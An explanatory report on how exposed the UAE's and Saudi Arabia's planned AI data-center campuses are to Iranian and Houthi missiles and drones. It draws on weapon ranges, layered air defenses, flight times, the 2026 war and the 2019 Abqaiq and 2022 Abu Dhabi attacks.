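# Gulf AI campuses within range of Iranian and Houthi missiles and drones

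## The campuses, the weapons within range and the defenses around them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. An AI campus is a site with several data center buildings that share power and cooling and are used mainly to train or run AI models. Training produces a model, often on many thousands of chips working in sync, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both governments want frontier compute, meaning chip clusters large enough to train or serve the most capable models.

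Both countries also lie within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and much of Saudi Arabia lies within range of the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls north-western Yemen. Until 2026, the danger to Gulf data centers had to be inferred from attacks on other targets, such as a Saudi oil plant in 2019, the city of Abu Dhabi in 2022 and a US air base in Qatar in 2025. The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more direct evidence, including hits on Amazon data centers and an Iranian threat that named the largest campus.

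### What the two countries set out to build

Operators measure a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt runs about half a million of Nvidia's top chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, and few other industrial sites hold that much value in so small an area.

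The current plans date from May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. In the UAE, the Abu Dhabi company G42 committed to building a 5 GW campus, including Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, a new AI company under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, aimed for 1.9 GW by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034.

US companies had practical reasons to build in the Gulf. A developer in the United States can wait years for a large grid connection. The Gulf states have gas, sun, empty land and governments that can approve a site quickly, and their sovereign funds were already looking for AI investments. The UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The war has not removed these advantages. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) quotes Mohammed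 Suleiman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that the UAE still has "the energy, land and political will to build AI capabilities at scale".

The Gulf states lacked chips. The Biden administration had written a rule to cap exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the Trump administration dropped it in the same week as the tour. In return, Washington wanted the Gulf states to distance themselves from China. The UAE had already gone some way towards this. DW cites a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that the country cut its AI ties with China in 2023. US officials still asked for guarantees that no chips would be passed on, and they argued that Gulf states unable to buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei. The chips were slow to follow the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department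 cleared G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, a small fraction of what a gigawatt of data center capacity needs.

Most public objections in 2025 were about that leakage or whether it was wise to put so much American computing abroad. Missiles came up less often.

### Three kinds of weapon

The figures below are rough public estimates for weapons that Iran builds and, in many cases, supplies to the Houthis. The cost estimates are the least certain.

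| | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile | One-way attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5,000 to 15,000 km/h at burnout | 700 to 900 km/h | about 180 km/h |
| Height | peaks at tens to hundreds of km | tens to hundreds of meters | under 100 m to about 4 km |
| Range | 300 to 2,000 km | up to about 1,650 km | 1,000 to 2,000 km |
| Warhead | 450 to 1,500 kg | tens to hundreds of kg | 30 to 90 kg |
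| Cost | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | hundreds of thousands of dollars | $20,000 to $50,000 |

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or so, then coasts on an arc largely determined by its speed and angle at burnout. A radar that tracks it for a few seconds can therefore estimate where it will land, but the missile's speed makes it hard to intercept. Some newer Iranian types also steer with fins on the way down, which makes them more accurate and their paths slightly harder to predict. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls most of Iran's missile force, announced in November 2026 that it had dropped its self-declared range limit of 2,000 km. This doesn't change which Gulf campuses are within range, because every site was already well inside the old limit.

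A cruise missile is like a small pilotless jet. It flies low, where hills and the curve of the earth hide it from radar, and it can follow a programmed route around a defended area to approach from the far side. Its warhead is usually smaller than a ballistic missile's.

The one-way attack drone is the cheap option. The best-known type, Iran's Shahed-136, is about 3.5 meters long and has a piston engine that drives a propeller. It flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. This works against a data center, which stays in place and can be located on satellite images, but the drone would need extra sensors to chase a moving ship well. Its 40 kilograms of explosive will not flatten a large building, but they could seriously damage chillers, transformers and fuel tanks, which commonly stand outdoors or on the roof.

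Some drones have small jet engines, which make them faster and more like cruise missiles. Iran can afford to send only the slower propeller drones by the hundred.

### What each layer of defense does

An interceptor is a missile that destroys another missile or a drone in flight. No single interceptor covers every height and speed, so the Gulf states have bought layered air defense, which combines systems for different heights and ranges. If one system misses a target, another can engage it.

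The highest layer of defense is THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that hits ballistic missiles at altitudes of roughly 40 to 150 km. Its interceptor has no explosive warhead and destroys the target by colliding with it. One battery can protect an area about 200 km across or more, enough to cover a city and its surroundings. It cannot engage drones or cruise missiles because they fly far below its minimum altitude.

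Patriot, also American, works lower, in the last few tens of kilometers of a ballistic missile's fall, and can also shoot at aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. The area it protects against ballistic missiles is much smaller, so battery placement matters a good deal. The UAE also fields the South Korean KM-SAM and the Israeli Barak-8 in roughly this middle band.

Defenders use short-range missiles and guns for point defense, the protection of a single site. The guns reach a few kilometers and the missiles perhaps 20. The Russian-made Pantsir carries both on one truck. Stopping a drone right over a campus is only a partial success, because the wreckage, with its fuel and sometimes its warhead, still falls on or near the buildings.

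Fighter aircraft shoot down many of the drones and cruise missiles. They can intercept a drone far out over the water, and some carry laser-guided rockets that cost tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as the target. British jets flew patrols over the Gulf in March 2026, and France sent Rafale fighters to the UAE. But aircraft need warning and fuel, and a government cannot keep enough of them airborne around the clock for months.

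Jamming disrupts the satellite navigation that many drones rely on. A jammed drone usually falls back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements and becomes less accurate over time. The drone may then miss its target by hundreds of meters, but on a campus with many buildings it can still hit another one. Jamming affects ballistic missiles less because they depend mostly on inertial guidance.

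Fast missiles and slow drones strain these layers differently. Against ballistic missiles, defenders are short of both time and interceptors. A standard THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, 48 in all. Crews commonly fire two at each incoming missile to raise the odds of a hit, so a full battery can engage 24 missiles before reloading. Each interceptor costs over $10 million. Patriot's most modern interceptor costs around $4 million, and Lockheed Martin built only about 600 in 2025 for all customers worldwide.

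Drones are hard to detect and can be expensive to shoot down. A small, slow object close to the ground produces a radar return much like that of a bird or a car, and radar software filters out such returns to keep the screen readable. Once a crew finds the drone, almost any air defense weapon can shoot it down, but a $4 million interceptor costs more than 100 times as much as a $35,000 drone. Guns and rockets cost less, but each one protects only a small part of a long coastline.

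The leak-through rate is the share of incoming weapons that the defenses do not stop. Adding layers lowers it because the layers' individual rates multiply. If an upper layer stops 80% of ballistic missiles and a lower layer stops 80% of the rest, then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, get through. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but in practice they can share radars and command posts. Iran evidently understood this weakness. In the first days of March 2026, it struck radar sites for THAAD batteries in Jordan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and reportedly destroyed at least one. Even a low rate can mean many hits if the attack is large. At 4%, two missiles out of 50 would get through, or 80 out of 2,000. The upper layer does not stop drones, so their leak-through rate depends entirely on the cheaper systems below it.

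### Distances and flight times

The city of Abu Dhabi is about 230 km from the nearest stretch of Iranian coast, around the port of Bandar Lengeh. Iran also holds two islands in the Gulf, Sirri and Abu Musa, that are 160 to 170 km from the city. Riyadh is about 600 km from the closest part of the Iranian coast. Saada, the Houthi heartland in northern Yemen, is about 900 km from Riyadh and 1,400 km from Abu Dhabi.

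The flight time of a drone or cruise missile is the distance it travels divided by its speed. For a ballistic missile on its most efficient arc, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, the flight time is √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration of gravity. On this arc, the missile's peak height is a quarter of its range. The climb under power adds at most a minute.

| Route | Distance | Drone at 180 km/h | Cruise missile at 750 km/h | Ballistic missile | Peak of the arc |
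|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian coast to Abu Dhabi | 230 km | 1 h 17 min | 18 min | 3.6 min | 58 km |
| Iranian coast to Riyadh | 600 km | 3 h 20 min | 48 min | 5.8 min | 150 km |
| Saada to Riyadh | 900 km | 5 h | 1 h 12 min | 7.1 min | 225 km |
| Saada to Abu Dhabi | 1,400 km | 7 h 47 min | 1 h 52 min | 8.9 min | 350 km |

These are the shortest distances, and missiles would probably travel farther because Iran keeps much of its missile force inland. A missile launched from near Shiraz would travel about 600 km to reach Abu Dhabi, the same distance as from Iran's coast to Riyadh.

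Four or five minutes leaves little time to react. US satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but confirming the track and sending an alert takes up part of that time. People on a campus can get to an inner room or a shelter, but operators cannot move the servers. Operators do save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so if they keep a copy in another country, a strike would lose them the machines and the hours of training since the last save. Finding another few hundred thousand chips on which to resume the run would be harder than recovering the saved state.

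The short distance also leaves THAAD, the top layer of defense, less time to intercept. A missile fired from the coast at Abu Dhabi peaks at about 58 km, so it spends only about two minutes above THAAD's minimum intercept altitude, compared with about five minutes for one fired at Riyadh.

Drones take over an hour to arrive even on the shortest route, but operators have only the time left after detection. A full hour would let them evacuate the site, shift users to data centers elsewhere, start the backup generators and shut off fuel lines. A ground radar on a 20-meter mast, however, can detect something flying 50 meters up only within about 48 km. That gives 16 minutes of warning for a drone and less than four for a cruise missile, which is no better than for a ballistic missile from the coast. A radar aircraft at 9 km can see out to about 420 km, enough to cover the whole width of the Gulf,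 so the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft that Australia offered the UAE in March 2026, was more useful than a single extra plane might sound.

An attacker can also use the differences in speed. For all three types of weapon to reach Abu Dhabi together, Iran would launch the drones about an hour before the cruise missiles and about 73 minutes before the ballistic missiles. The defenders would face all three at once, though the drones might also give them an hour's warning.

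Riyadh is farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, but still within range of Iranian missiles. The extra distance gives defenders more time and airspace to intercept an attack, and it rules out the shortest-range missiles, such as the older Fateh-110, whose 300 km range is enough to hit Abu Dhabi from the Iranian coast. But Riyadh also faces the Houthis to the south-west, and drones and cruise missiles from Yemen can cross hundreds of kilometers of nearly empty desert on the way.

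### The 2026 war in outline

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours Iran fired back at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states that host them. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow shipping route out of the Gulf. The UAE came under more missile and drone fire than any other country, and an Amazon data center there caught fire on 1 March. The closure of the strait and the American blockade that followed also affected the AI projects, with DW reporting delays to hardware deliveries.

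Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad broke down within days, the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports, and on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire with no end date. But US aircraft hit military sites in southern Iran and Tehran on 7 May, after Iranian forces had targeted American warships. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal. By the end of the month their forces were trading attacks again, and a US official quoted in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* described a new agreement to stop. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after attacks by both sides.

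Saudi Arabia entered a second war that same month. Its conflict with the Houthis, mostly quiet since a truce in 2022, reignited in July, and Houthi attacks on Saudi airports and energy facilities have intensified since, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia intercepts missiles as Houthis claim attacks on Riyadh*. The worst attack hit Riyadh's international airport on 10 October. Azhari and Alashray (2026), in *Houthi strike on Saudi airport kills 12*, reported 309 wounded and called it the deadliest attack in the kingdom in more than a decade. The death toll had reached 13 by the next day, when a projectile hit the airport again and killed one more person. Choukeir, El Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *One dead in new attack on Saudi airport*, collected reports from that day that Saudi forces had also shot down a cruise missile near the airport, a drone in the Eastern Province and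 a ballistic missile bound for the south-western city of Khamis Mushait.

There were more talks between Iran and the United States in the autumn, and more attacks on tankers. Iran's discussions with Qatari mediators lasted days and ended with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2 November 2026). In mid-November Iran launched drones and missiles at US radars and bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, ending a lull of about two months in its strikes on Gulf territory.

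Fighting continued on both fronts in the first week of December. The US-Iranian talks had stalled, and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The American blockade remained in place. On 6 December an unknown projectile struck a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast.

The Houthis, meanwhile, were firing deep into Saudi Arabia. Saudi air defenses shot down one ballistic missile heading for Riyadh and two heading for the Eastern Region, on the Gulf coast, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's 29 November report, *Saudi Arabia Downs Houthi Missiles Headed Towards Riyadh, Eastern Region* (2026). They destroyed another heading for the Riyadh area on 5 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia destroyed ballistic missile launched by Houthis towards Riyadh*. In *Saudi-led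 coalition launches response as Houthis threaten strikes targeting Riyadh*, Cheriyan (2026) reported the same day that a different missile had hit a pier at Farasan port, on an island in the Red Sea, and that the Houthis were threatening further strikes on the capital.

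## Abqaiq, September 2019: drones and cruise missiles against a defended oil plant

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two sites owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and stopped more than half of the kingdom's oil production. Of the attacks before 2026, this one most resembles a strike on an AI campus, because the main target was a large, fixed and very valuable industrial plant with air defenses around it.

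Abqaiq is the world's largest crude processing plant. Oil comes out of the ground mixed with gas and is too volatile to ship. Abqaiq separates the gas, then stabilizes the crude in tall towers that remove hydrogen sulfide and make the oil safe to load (Greenley, Ratner and Blanchard, 2019, *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*). Before the attack, the plant processed about 4.9 million barrels a day and had capacity for 7 million. The second target, the Khurais oil field, lies about 175 km to the west and processes its own oil, up to 1.5 million barrels a day.

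### The weapons and the damage

Saudi officials counted at least 25 weapons. According to a December report by the United Nations (2019), they told UN staff that at least 18 drones attacked Abqaiq, four cruise missiles hit Khurais and three more missiles fell short. News outlets disagreed about the intended target of those three. Argus Media's *Riyadh says Iranian weapons used in attacks* (2019) reported that all seven missiles were aimed at Khurais, while RFE/RL reported that three fell short of Abqaiq. The UN staff found that the number of impact points fitted the Saudi figures better than the Houthi ones.

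The weapons were accurate enough to hit individual pieces of equipment. Greenley and colleagues cite a Bloomberg count of 16 hits at Abqaiq, five on stabilization towers and 11 on gas-separation equipment. Other readings of the satellite images differ by a few hits. At Khurais, four towers were damaged, which would fit one missile per tower. By these counts, about 20 of the 25 weapons hit something important, and three of the other five crashed on their own. There is no evidence that the defenders shot down any of the 25, so the leak-through rate was effectively 100%.

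The attack killed nobody, and the fires were out within seven hours, but it cut output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about 5% of world supply. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from $60.22 to $69.02 by the close of the next trading day, then lost most of that gain within two weeks.

### Eleven days to recover

Early forecasts were gloomy. Blas and Lee (2019) reported for Bloomberg that Aramco officials had told a foreign diplomat to expect a "severe" disruption lasting weeks and months. The consultancy Rystad Energy thought the towers needed parts and expertise that would take time to find. It expected Abqaiq to reach only 90% of capacity by mid-November, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi officials see early supply recovery*.

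Oil flowed again much sooner than that. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, said Khurais was operating within 24 hours and part of Abqaiq within 48, according to S&P Global Platts' *Aramco may restore full Saudi crude production capacity earlier than end-Nov target* (2019). Khurais was reportedly at only 30% after that day. Saudi Aramco says production returned to its pre-attack level on 25 September, 11 days after the attack. Sources quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Aramco Restores Oil Output Earlier than Expected* put Abqaiq at about 4.9 million barrels a day around then, up from 3 million on the Monday of that week.

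The repairs took much longer. In *A primer on the Saudi Aramco IPO*, Craig describes a satellite image from 25 October that shows scaffolding around two stabilization towers and cranes beside them. Aramco aimed to restore its full capacity of 12 million barrels a day by the end of November. Rystad seems to have been roughly right about the repairs but wrong about the output. Abqaiq had been running at 70% of its maximum, so it could return to normal output with almost a third of its capacity still offline.

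Saudi Arabia also had spare production capacity, usually 1.5 to 2 million barrels a day, and Aramco raised output from offshore fields that the attack had not hit. The company sold oil from storage at home and abroad, and gave some customers heavier crude than they had ordered. Craig, who writes for the satellite-data firm Ursa, reports that stocks inside the kingdom fell by 15% in the two weeks to 26 September.

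The head of Aramco's trading arm said the company had not missed or canceled any shipments, according to The National's *Saudi Aramco restores production to pre-attack levels, says trading unit CEO*. That does not rule out late deliveries, and Blas and Lee reported that Aramco had warned some customers of delays in October.

### Why the defenses did not stop it

Abqaiq's defenses reportedly included Patriot, 35 mm guns directed by Skyguard radars, and Shahine, a version of a French short-range missile. Middle East Forum's *Are Air Defense Systems Ready to Confront Drone Swarms?* lists these systems and notes that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had named the plant as a potential target only a month before the attack.

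The Saudis had bought these weapons to counter other threats. Patriot's main task in the kingdom was to stop ballistic missiles from Yemen. Michael Duitsman, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CNN (2019) that the defenses at Abqaiq were meant for manned aircraft. According to an analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank, the Skyguard guns and Shahine missiles were also meant for manned aircraft.

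The weapons also flew low and came from an unexpected direction. US officials told The Wall Street Journal (*U.S., Saudi Military Forces Failed to Detect Attack on Oil Facilities*) that the weapons appeared to have stayed under radar coverage and that the US and Saudi militaries had been watching the border with Yemen. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which monitors sanctions there, found that the weapons reached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east, according to a passage quoted by the conflict-research organization Crisis Group. Patriot's radar covers only a sector, so a battery facing south detects little coming from the north.

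Accounts of what happened at the batteries are mostly conjecture. Duitsman suggested that the Patriot battery was switched off, or that the plant, its housing and a nearby village blocked the radar's view, according to Defense Mirror's *Patriot Missile Batteries Under Fire For Missing Yemeni Drones*. The defenders would then have depended on the short-range radars, which can detect a full-size aircraft at 20 km. Duitsman assumed 10 km for a small drone, which would cover that distance in 3 minutes 20 seconds at 180 km/h. He estimated to CNN that the defenders would have had two minutes' warning or less, if the radars detected the drones at all.

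The guns had even less time, because they reach about 4 km, which a drone crosses in 80 seconds. If all 18 drones had arrived together, a single gun would have had about four seconds for each.

The Washington Institute analysis partly blames training. Crews on the Yemen front had learned to use human spotters to point their radars at small targets, while the northern defenses failed to use readily available information. But the analysis also concludes that interception would have been difficult and risky even with a proper warning.

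For an AI campus, the wasted warning time may matter more than which weapons were used. A drone launched from the Iranian coast 300 km away would have flown for about 1 hour 40 minutes, but the defenders probably had only two or three minutes of warning. An article in The Hill after the attack called for elevated sensors and radar coverage in every direction. *US Deploying Air and Missile Defenses to Saudi Arabia* (Dahlgren, 2019) lists the first American reinforcements as one Patriot battery, four Sentinel radars and 200 personnel. A Sentinel can detect a drone 75 km away if the drone flies high enough to be above the horizon. At 180 km/h, that gives 25 minutes of warning, so the radars were arguably more useful to a site like Abqaiq than the extra interceptors.

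### Who launched it

The Houthis claimed the attack within hours and said they had sent ten drones. Saudi Arabia rejected the claim. Its defense ministry displayed wreckage of what it called Iranian weapons, said they had flown from the north, and described the attack as "unquestionably sponsored by Iran", according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Aramco Attack Sponsored by Iran*. The Saudis were still trying to find the launch site, but US officials said the weapons came from Iranian territory. France, Germany and the United Kingdom also held Iran responsible. Iran denied any part in the attack.

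The UN Secretariat examined the wreckage to determine where the weapons were made. Its mandate covered arms transfers from Iran, so it set aside the other circumstances of the attack. In the December 2019 report, it could not yet confirm that the weapons were Iranian. The cruise missiles resembled the Quds, a model the Houthis had displayed in July 2019, but nobody had shown that the Houthis possessed the triangular-winged drone that hit Abqaiq.

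Six months later the UN Secretariat concluded that both the missiles and the drones were of Iranian origin, on evidence set out in *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020). A manufacturer had traced two pressure sensors from the missiles' fuel system to a March 2018 shipment to its distributor in Iran. Missile sections that US forces had seized at sea off Yemen in November 2019 matched the wreckage, down to the reference numbers. The drones' engines and gyroscopes resembled those of known Iranian aircraft. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said the United States had "coerced the Secretariat", according to Crisis Group.

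Iranian manufacture doesn't establish who fired the weapons. The seizure at sea suggests that Iran was sending the same type of missile towards Yemen. The Secretariat did not name a launch site or an attacker in either report.

The stronger evidence against the Houthi claim is range. Washington Institute's *UN Exposes Houthi Reliance on Iranian Weapons*, by the Iran specialist Farzin Nadimi, reports that the Panel of Experts used the wreckage and likely fuel capacity to estimate a range of 540 to 900 km for the drones and 700 to 800 km for the missiles. The panel put the distance from Houthi territory at 1,200 km for Abqaiq and 1,000 km for Khurais. Nadimi thinks the real distances were closer to 1,000 and 900 km, which would leave a gap of only about 100 km at the top of the range estimates. However, a weapon from Yemen would have had to fly past its target and turn back to arrive from the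 north, and that detour would have widened the gap.

The panel's conclusion became more cautious before publication. According to media reports, the panel wrote in a confidential version that the Houthis "did not launch" the attacks. In the published report, as quoted by Crisis Group, it described them as "unlikely to be responsible". The US State Department nevertheless presented the report as proof that the Houthis could not have carried out the attacks and as support for blaming Iran (Iran Watch, *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report*, 2020).

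Ruling out Yemen still leaves several possible launch points. Nadimi calculates from the engine's fuel consumption that the drones could fly only 180 to 300 km. That would fit a launch from an IRGC base near the Iranian port of Dayyer, 306 km from Abqaiq, from Iran's Farsi Island, 230 km away, from a vessel in the Gulf, or from inside Saudi Arabia. The panel did not rule out launches from the sea, the air or Saudi territory. Iran is by far the most likely culprit, but the evidence for a launch from its soil is largely American intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The range argument against Yemen also applies only to the weapons used in 2019, and the Houthis have since hit targets farther away.

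### What a chip cluster has in reserve

Abqaiq was vulnerable because half of Aramco's crude passed through one plant, and much of that plant's critical equipment stood in the open. An AI campus concentrates value in a similar way, with substations and cooling equipment in place of the towers. But its data center buildings have the advantage of operating in parallel, so one can keep running while another burns if their shared power and cooling survive. Crude must pass through each stage of processing in turn, so damage to the towers holds up oil from undamaged wells.

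Aramco had spare capacity because the Saudi government requires it to be able to raise production quickly. S&P Global reported that the company spent $15 billion on "sustaining maximum spare capacity" in 2019, though a sum that large may cover the upkeep of all its capacity. Aramco had no business interruption insurance, so spare capacity was its main protection.

A chip cluster has much less spare capacity. Chips are the most expensive part of a campus and go out of date within a few years, so an operator has a strong incentive to keep them all busy. The nearest equivalent to idle wells is being able to choose which jobs to run. The operator can keep users online by pausing a training run and using those chips for inference, or by serving a smaller model, much as Aramco delivered heavier crude. A company with large sites in several countries has more room to do this than a national company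 with most of its chips at home.

Oil stored in Rotterdam can replace lost production. AI campuses have no real equivalent, because unused chip time can't be saved for later. Copies of models and training runs kept abroad are no substitute, since they are useless without chips.

Aramco's 11-day recovery probably depended less on spare parts than on spare capacity and storage, since the towers were still under repair in late October. An AI campus would depend more on spare parts. Its operator could stock transformers, pumps and chillers, which cost far less than the chips, and a strike that hit only this equipment might leave most of the chips usable. The data centers that Iran hit in 2026 provide some actual repair times.

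Replacing chips would be much harder. Aramco lost about 54% of its processing capacity. The same share of a 1 GW campus would be 540 MW, or about 270,000 chips at 2 kW each. That is almost eight times the 35,000 the US approved for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025, and the replacements would need export licenses too.

Aramco's repair crews also had the advantage of working undisturbed. The Houthis declared a ceasefire within a week, and neither plant was attacked again that autumn. In 2026, by contrast, Iran kept firing on the Gulf states for weeks.

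## Abu Dhabi, January 2022, and the reach of the Houthis since

The UN panel thought the weapons used at Abqaiq could fly 900 km at most. Little more than two years later, in January 2022, the Houthis hit Abu Dhabi, about 1,400 km from their heartland. The attacks were small, but they showed that the Houthis as well as Iran could reach the UAE's capital.

### Three attacks in two weeks

On 17 January the Houthis fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at Abu Dhabi. Three tanker trucks exploded at a fuel depot of the state oil company, ADNOC, in the industrial district of Mussafah. The explosions killed two Indians and a Pakistani and wounded six others. A smaller fire broke out on a construction site at the international airport. Police suspected that drones had started both fires.

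The defenses stopped some of the weapons. According to two anonymous sources in Defense News' *THAAD in first operational use destroys midrange ballistic missile in Houthi attack* (2022), an Emirati THAAD battery destroyed a ballistic missile heading for an oil facility near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US and French forces. This was the first known use of THAAD in combat, more than 13 years after the US Army activated its first battery.

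Early on 24 January the Houthis fired two ballistic missiles at Al Dhafra. AP (2022) reported that Emirati and US forces intercepted both over Abu Dhabi while the 2,000 American troops at the base sheltered in bunkers. US crews fired Patriots while the Emiratis were also engaging the missiles, so it is hard to tell whose interceptors hit. The UAE's defense ministry said one of its F-16s then destroyed the launcher in northern Yemen.

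The third attack, on 31 January, coincided with the first visit to the UAE by an Israeli president. The Houthis claimed hits in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The UAE defense ministry said it had destroyed one ballistic missile and that the fragments fell outside populated areas (S&P Global, *UAE foils Houthi attack on its territories in third Jan incident*, 2022).

The defenders therefore stopped all four ballistic missiles in these reports, and drones probably did the fatal damage. Binnie (2022) reported for the defense publisher Janes that the head of US Central Command credited the UAE with "the first two combat employments" of THAAD. One of the country's two THAAD systems guarded the energy industry at Al-Ruwais and the other stood about 40 km north-east of Abu Dhabi city, but neither could engage drones. Nobody has published a full count of the weapons fired on 17 January, so the share that got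 through is unknown.

### A capital that had sold itself as safe

Earlier attacks had come close to the UAE but had "never indisputably" landed on its soil, according to AP. The Houthis claimed to have hit Abu Dhabi's airport in 2018, and the UAE denied it. The UAE's reputation for safety mattered because foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and can leave. In January 2022 Dubai was also hosting a world's fair, Expo 2020. The Houthi military spokesman, Yahya Saree, suggested that visitors go elsewhere and told foreign companies to leave the country.

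The Houthis' grievance was the UAE's role in Yemen. The UAE had withdrawn most of its own troops by 2020 but still backed local forces there, and in early January 2022 one of these, the Giants Brigades, drove the Houthis out of the oil-producing province of Shabwa. On 28 January the brigades announced that they were pulling back. The Houthis fired once more, three days later, and then stopped. It isn't clear that the attacks caused the pullback, but the Houthis had reason to think that a few missiles had won them a concession.

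On 16 January, the day before the first attack, the UAE agreed to buy South Korea's KM-SAM air defense system for about $3.5 billion. Later in 2022 it acquired Israeli systems, and in August the US State Department approved the sale of 96 more THAAD interceptors for about $2.2 billion, enough to engage 48 missiles at two interceptors each. The THAAD order added to missile defenses that had already worked, while the Israeli systems did more to improve the weaker defenses against drones. The United States also sent F-22 fighters and a destroyer.

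The UAE also tried to make attacks less likely. In February 2022 the UN Security Council, on which it held a seat, called the Houthis a terrorist group and extended an arms embargo to the whole movement. In April the UN brokered a truce in Yemen, and in August the UAE sent an ambassador back to Tehran after more than six years. Iran still fired on the UAE in 2026, but the Houthis do not appear to have attacked it since January 2022.

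### Ships, Israel and two years of bombing

After the Gaza war began in October 2023, the Houthis turned to attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. They attacked more than 100 by the end of 2024 and sank two, then sank two more in July 2025. They were the first force to use anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat. Most of the ships were close to Yemen, so the attacks are better evidence of the arsenal's size than of its range.

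The attacks on Israel are better evidence of the Houthis' range. In July 2024 a Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv after a roundabout flight that the Israeli military estimated at about 2,600 km. Israeli operators detected it but did not classify it as a threat. A drone with that range could take a detour of more than 1,000 km on the way to Abu Dhabi and arrive from the sea, avoiding many of the Saudi defenses on the direct route.

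In May 2025 a Houthi ballistic missile landed beside an access road at Ben Gurion Airport, about 1,900 km from Saada. An Israeli interceptor and an American THAAD battery reportedly missed it. That September, drones hit the arrivals hall at another Israeli airport and wounded about 20 people in the resort of Eilat. The Houthis stopped firing when a ceasefire took effect in Gaza in October 2025.

By then the Houthis had been under attack for almost two years. The United States and Britain bombed their launchers and depots from January 2024 to January 2025, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in a heavier campaign from March to May 2025. Israel began its own strikes in July 2024 and killed the Houthi prime minister and military chief of staff in 2025. Outsiders could not tell how much of the arsenal was left, because the Houthis keep much of it underground and can assemble drones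 and missiles from smuggled parts. Their attacks in 2026 suggest they kept or rebuilt a good deal of it.

### Late into Iran's war

The Houthis stayed out of the 2026 war for its first month, although their leader said their "hands are on the trigger". Observers suggested that they wanted a settlement with Saudi Arabia and did not want to fight on several fronts. According to press reports in mid-March, they were waiting for a signal from Tehran, which would come if US operations weakened Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Their losses in 2025 may also have made them cautious, and the threat to close the Red Sea's southern entrance was arguably more useful to Iran than closing it.

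The Houthis joined in on 28 March by firing at Israel. They launched roughly a dozen missiles and drones before the 8 April ceasefire, according to Israeli statements, and most were shot down. They then paused until June, when they fired a few more.

The Houthis threatened the UAE without attacking it. In March they warned that the UAE and Bahrain would be "the first to lose" if they joined an effort to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. At the end of 2025, after falling out with Saudi Arabia, the UAE had announced the withdrawal of its last troops from Yemen. This removed much of the grievance behind the 2022 attacks and may be one reason the Houthis held back. Another possible reason is that Iran was already firing far more at the UAE than the Houthis could have added.

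### A war of their own with Saudi Arabia

The war with Saudi Arabia began separately. In July the Saudi-led coalition bombed Sanaa's airport and the Houthis fired back, in the biggest escalation since the 2022 truce, according to CNA's *Yemen's Houthis threaten attacks on Saudi oil facilities* (2026). Later that month a Houthi attack hit an Aramco refinery at Jizan, near the border. By October the Houthis were hitting targets much deeper inside Saudi Arabia.

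Some of these targets are almost as far from Yemen as Abu Dhabi is. Dhahran, on the Gulf coast, is about 1,200 km from Saada. On 13 October the coalition shot down a ballistic missile bound for Dhahran, and debris fell in a residential area, according to Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition intercepts, destroys 6 missiles, 3 drones across Saudi Arabia* (2026).

*Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026) cites an intelligence assessment with the best available figures for the defense: Saudi forces stopped 252 of 278 attacks over five months. About 9% got through, or one every six days. Whoever passed the assessment to the newspaper may have wanted the defenses to look good, so the real rate could be higher. Even if the figures are right, one of the 26 attacks that got through may have been the airport strike that killed 13 people.

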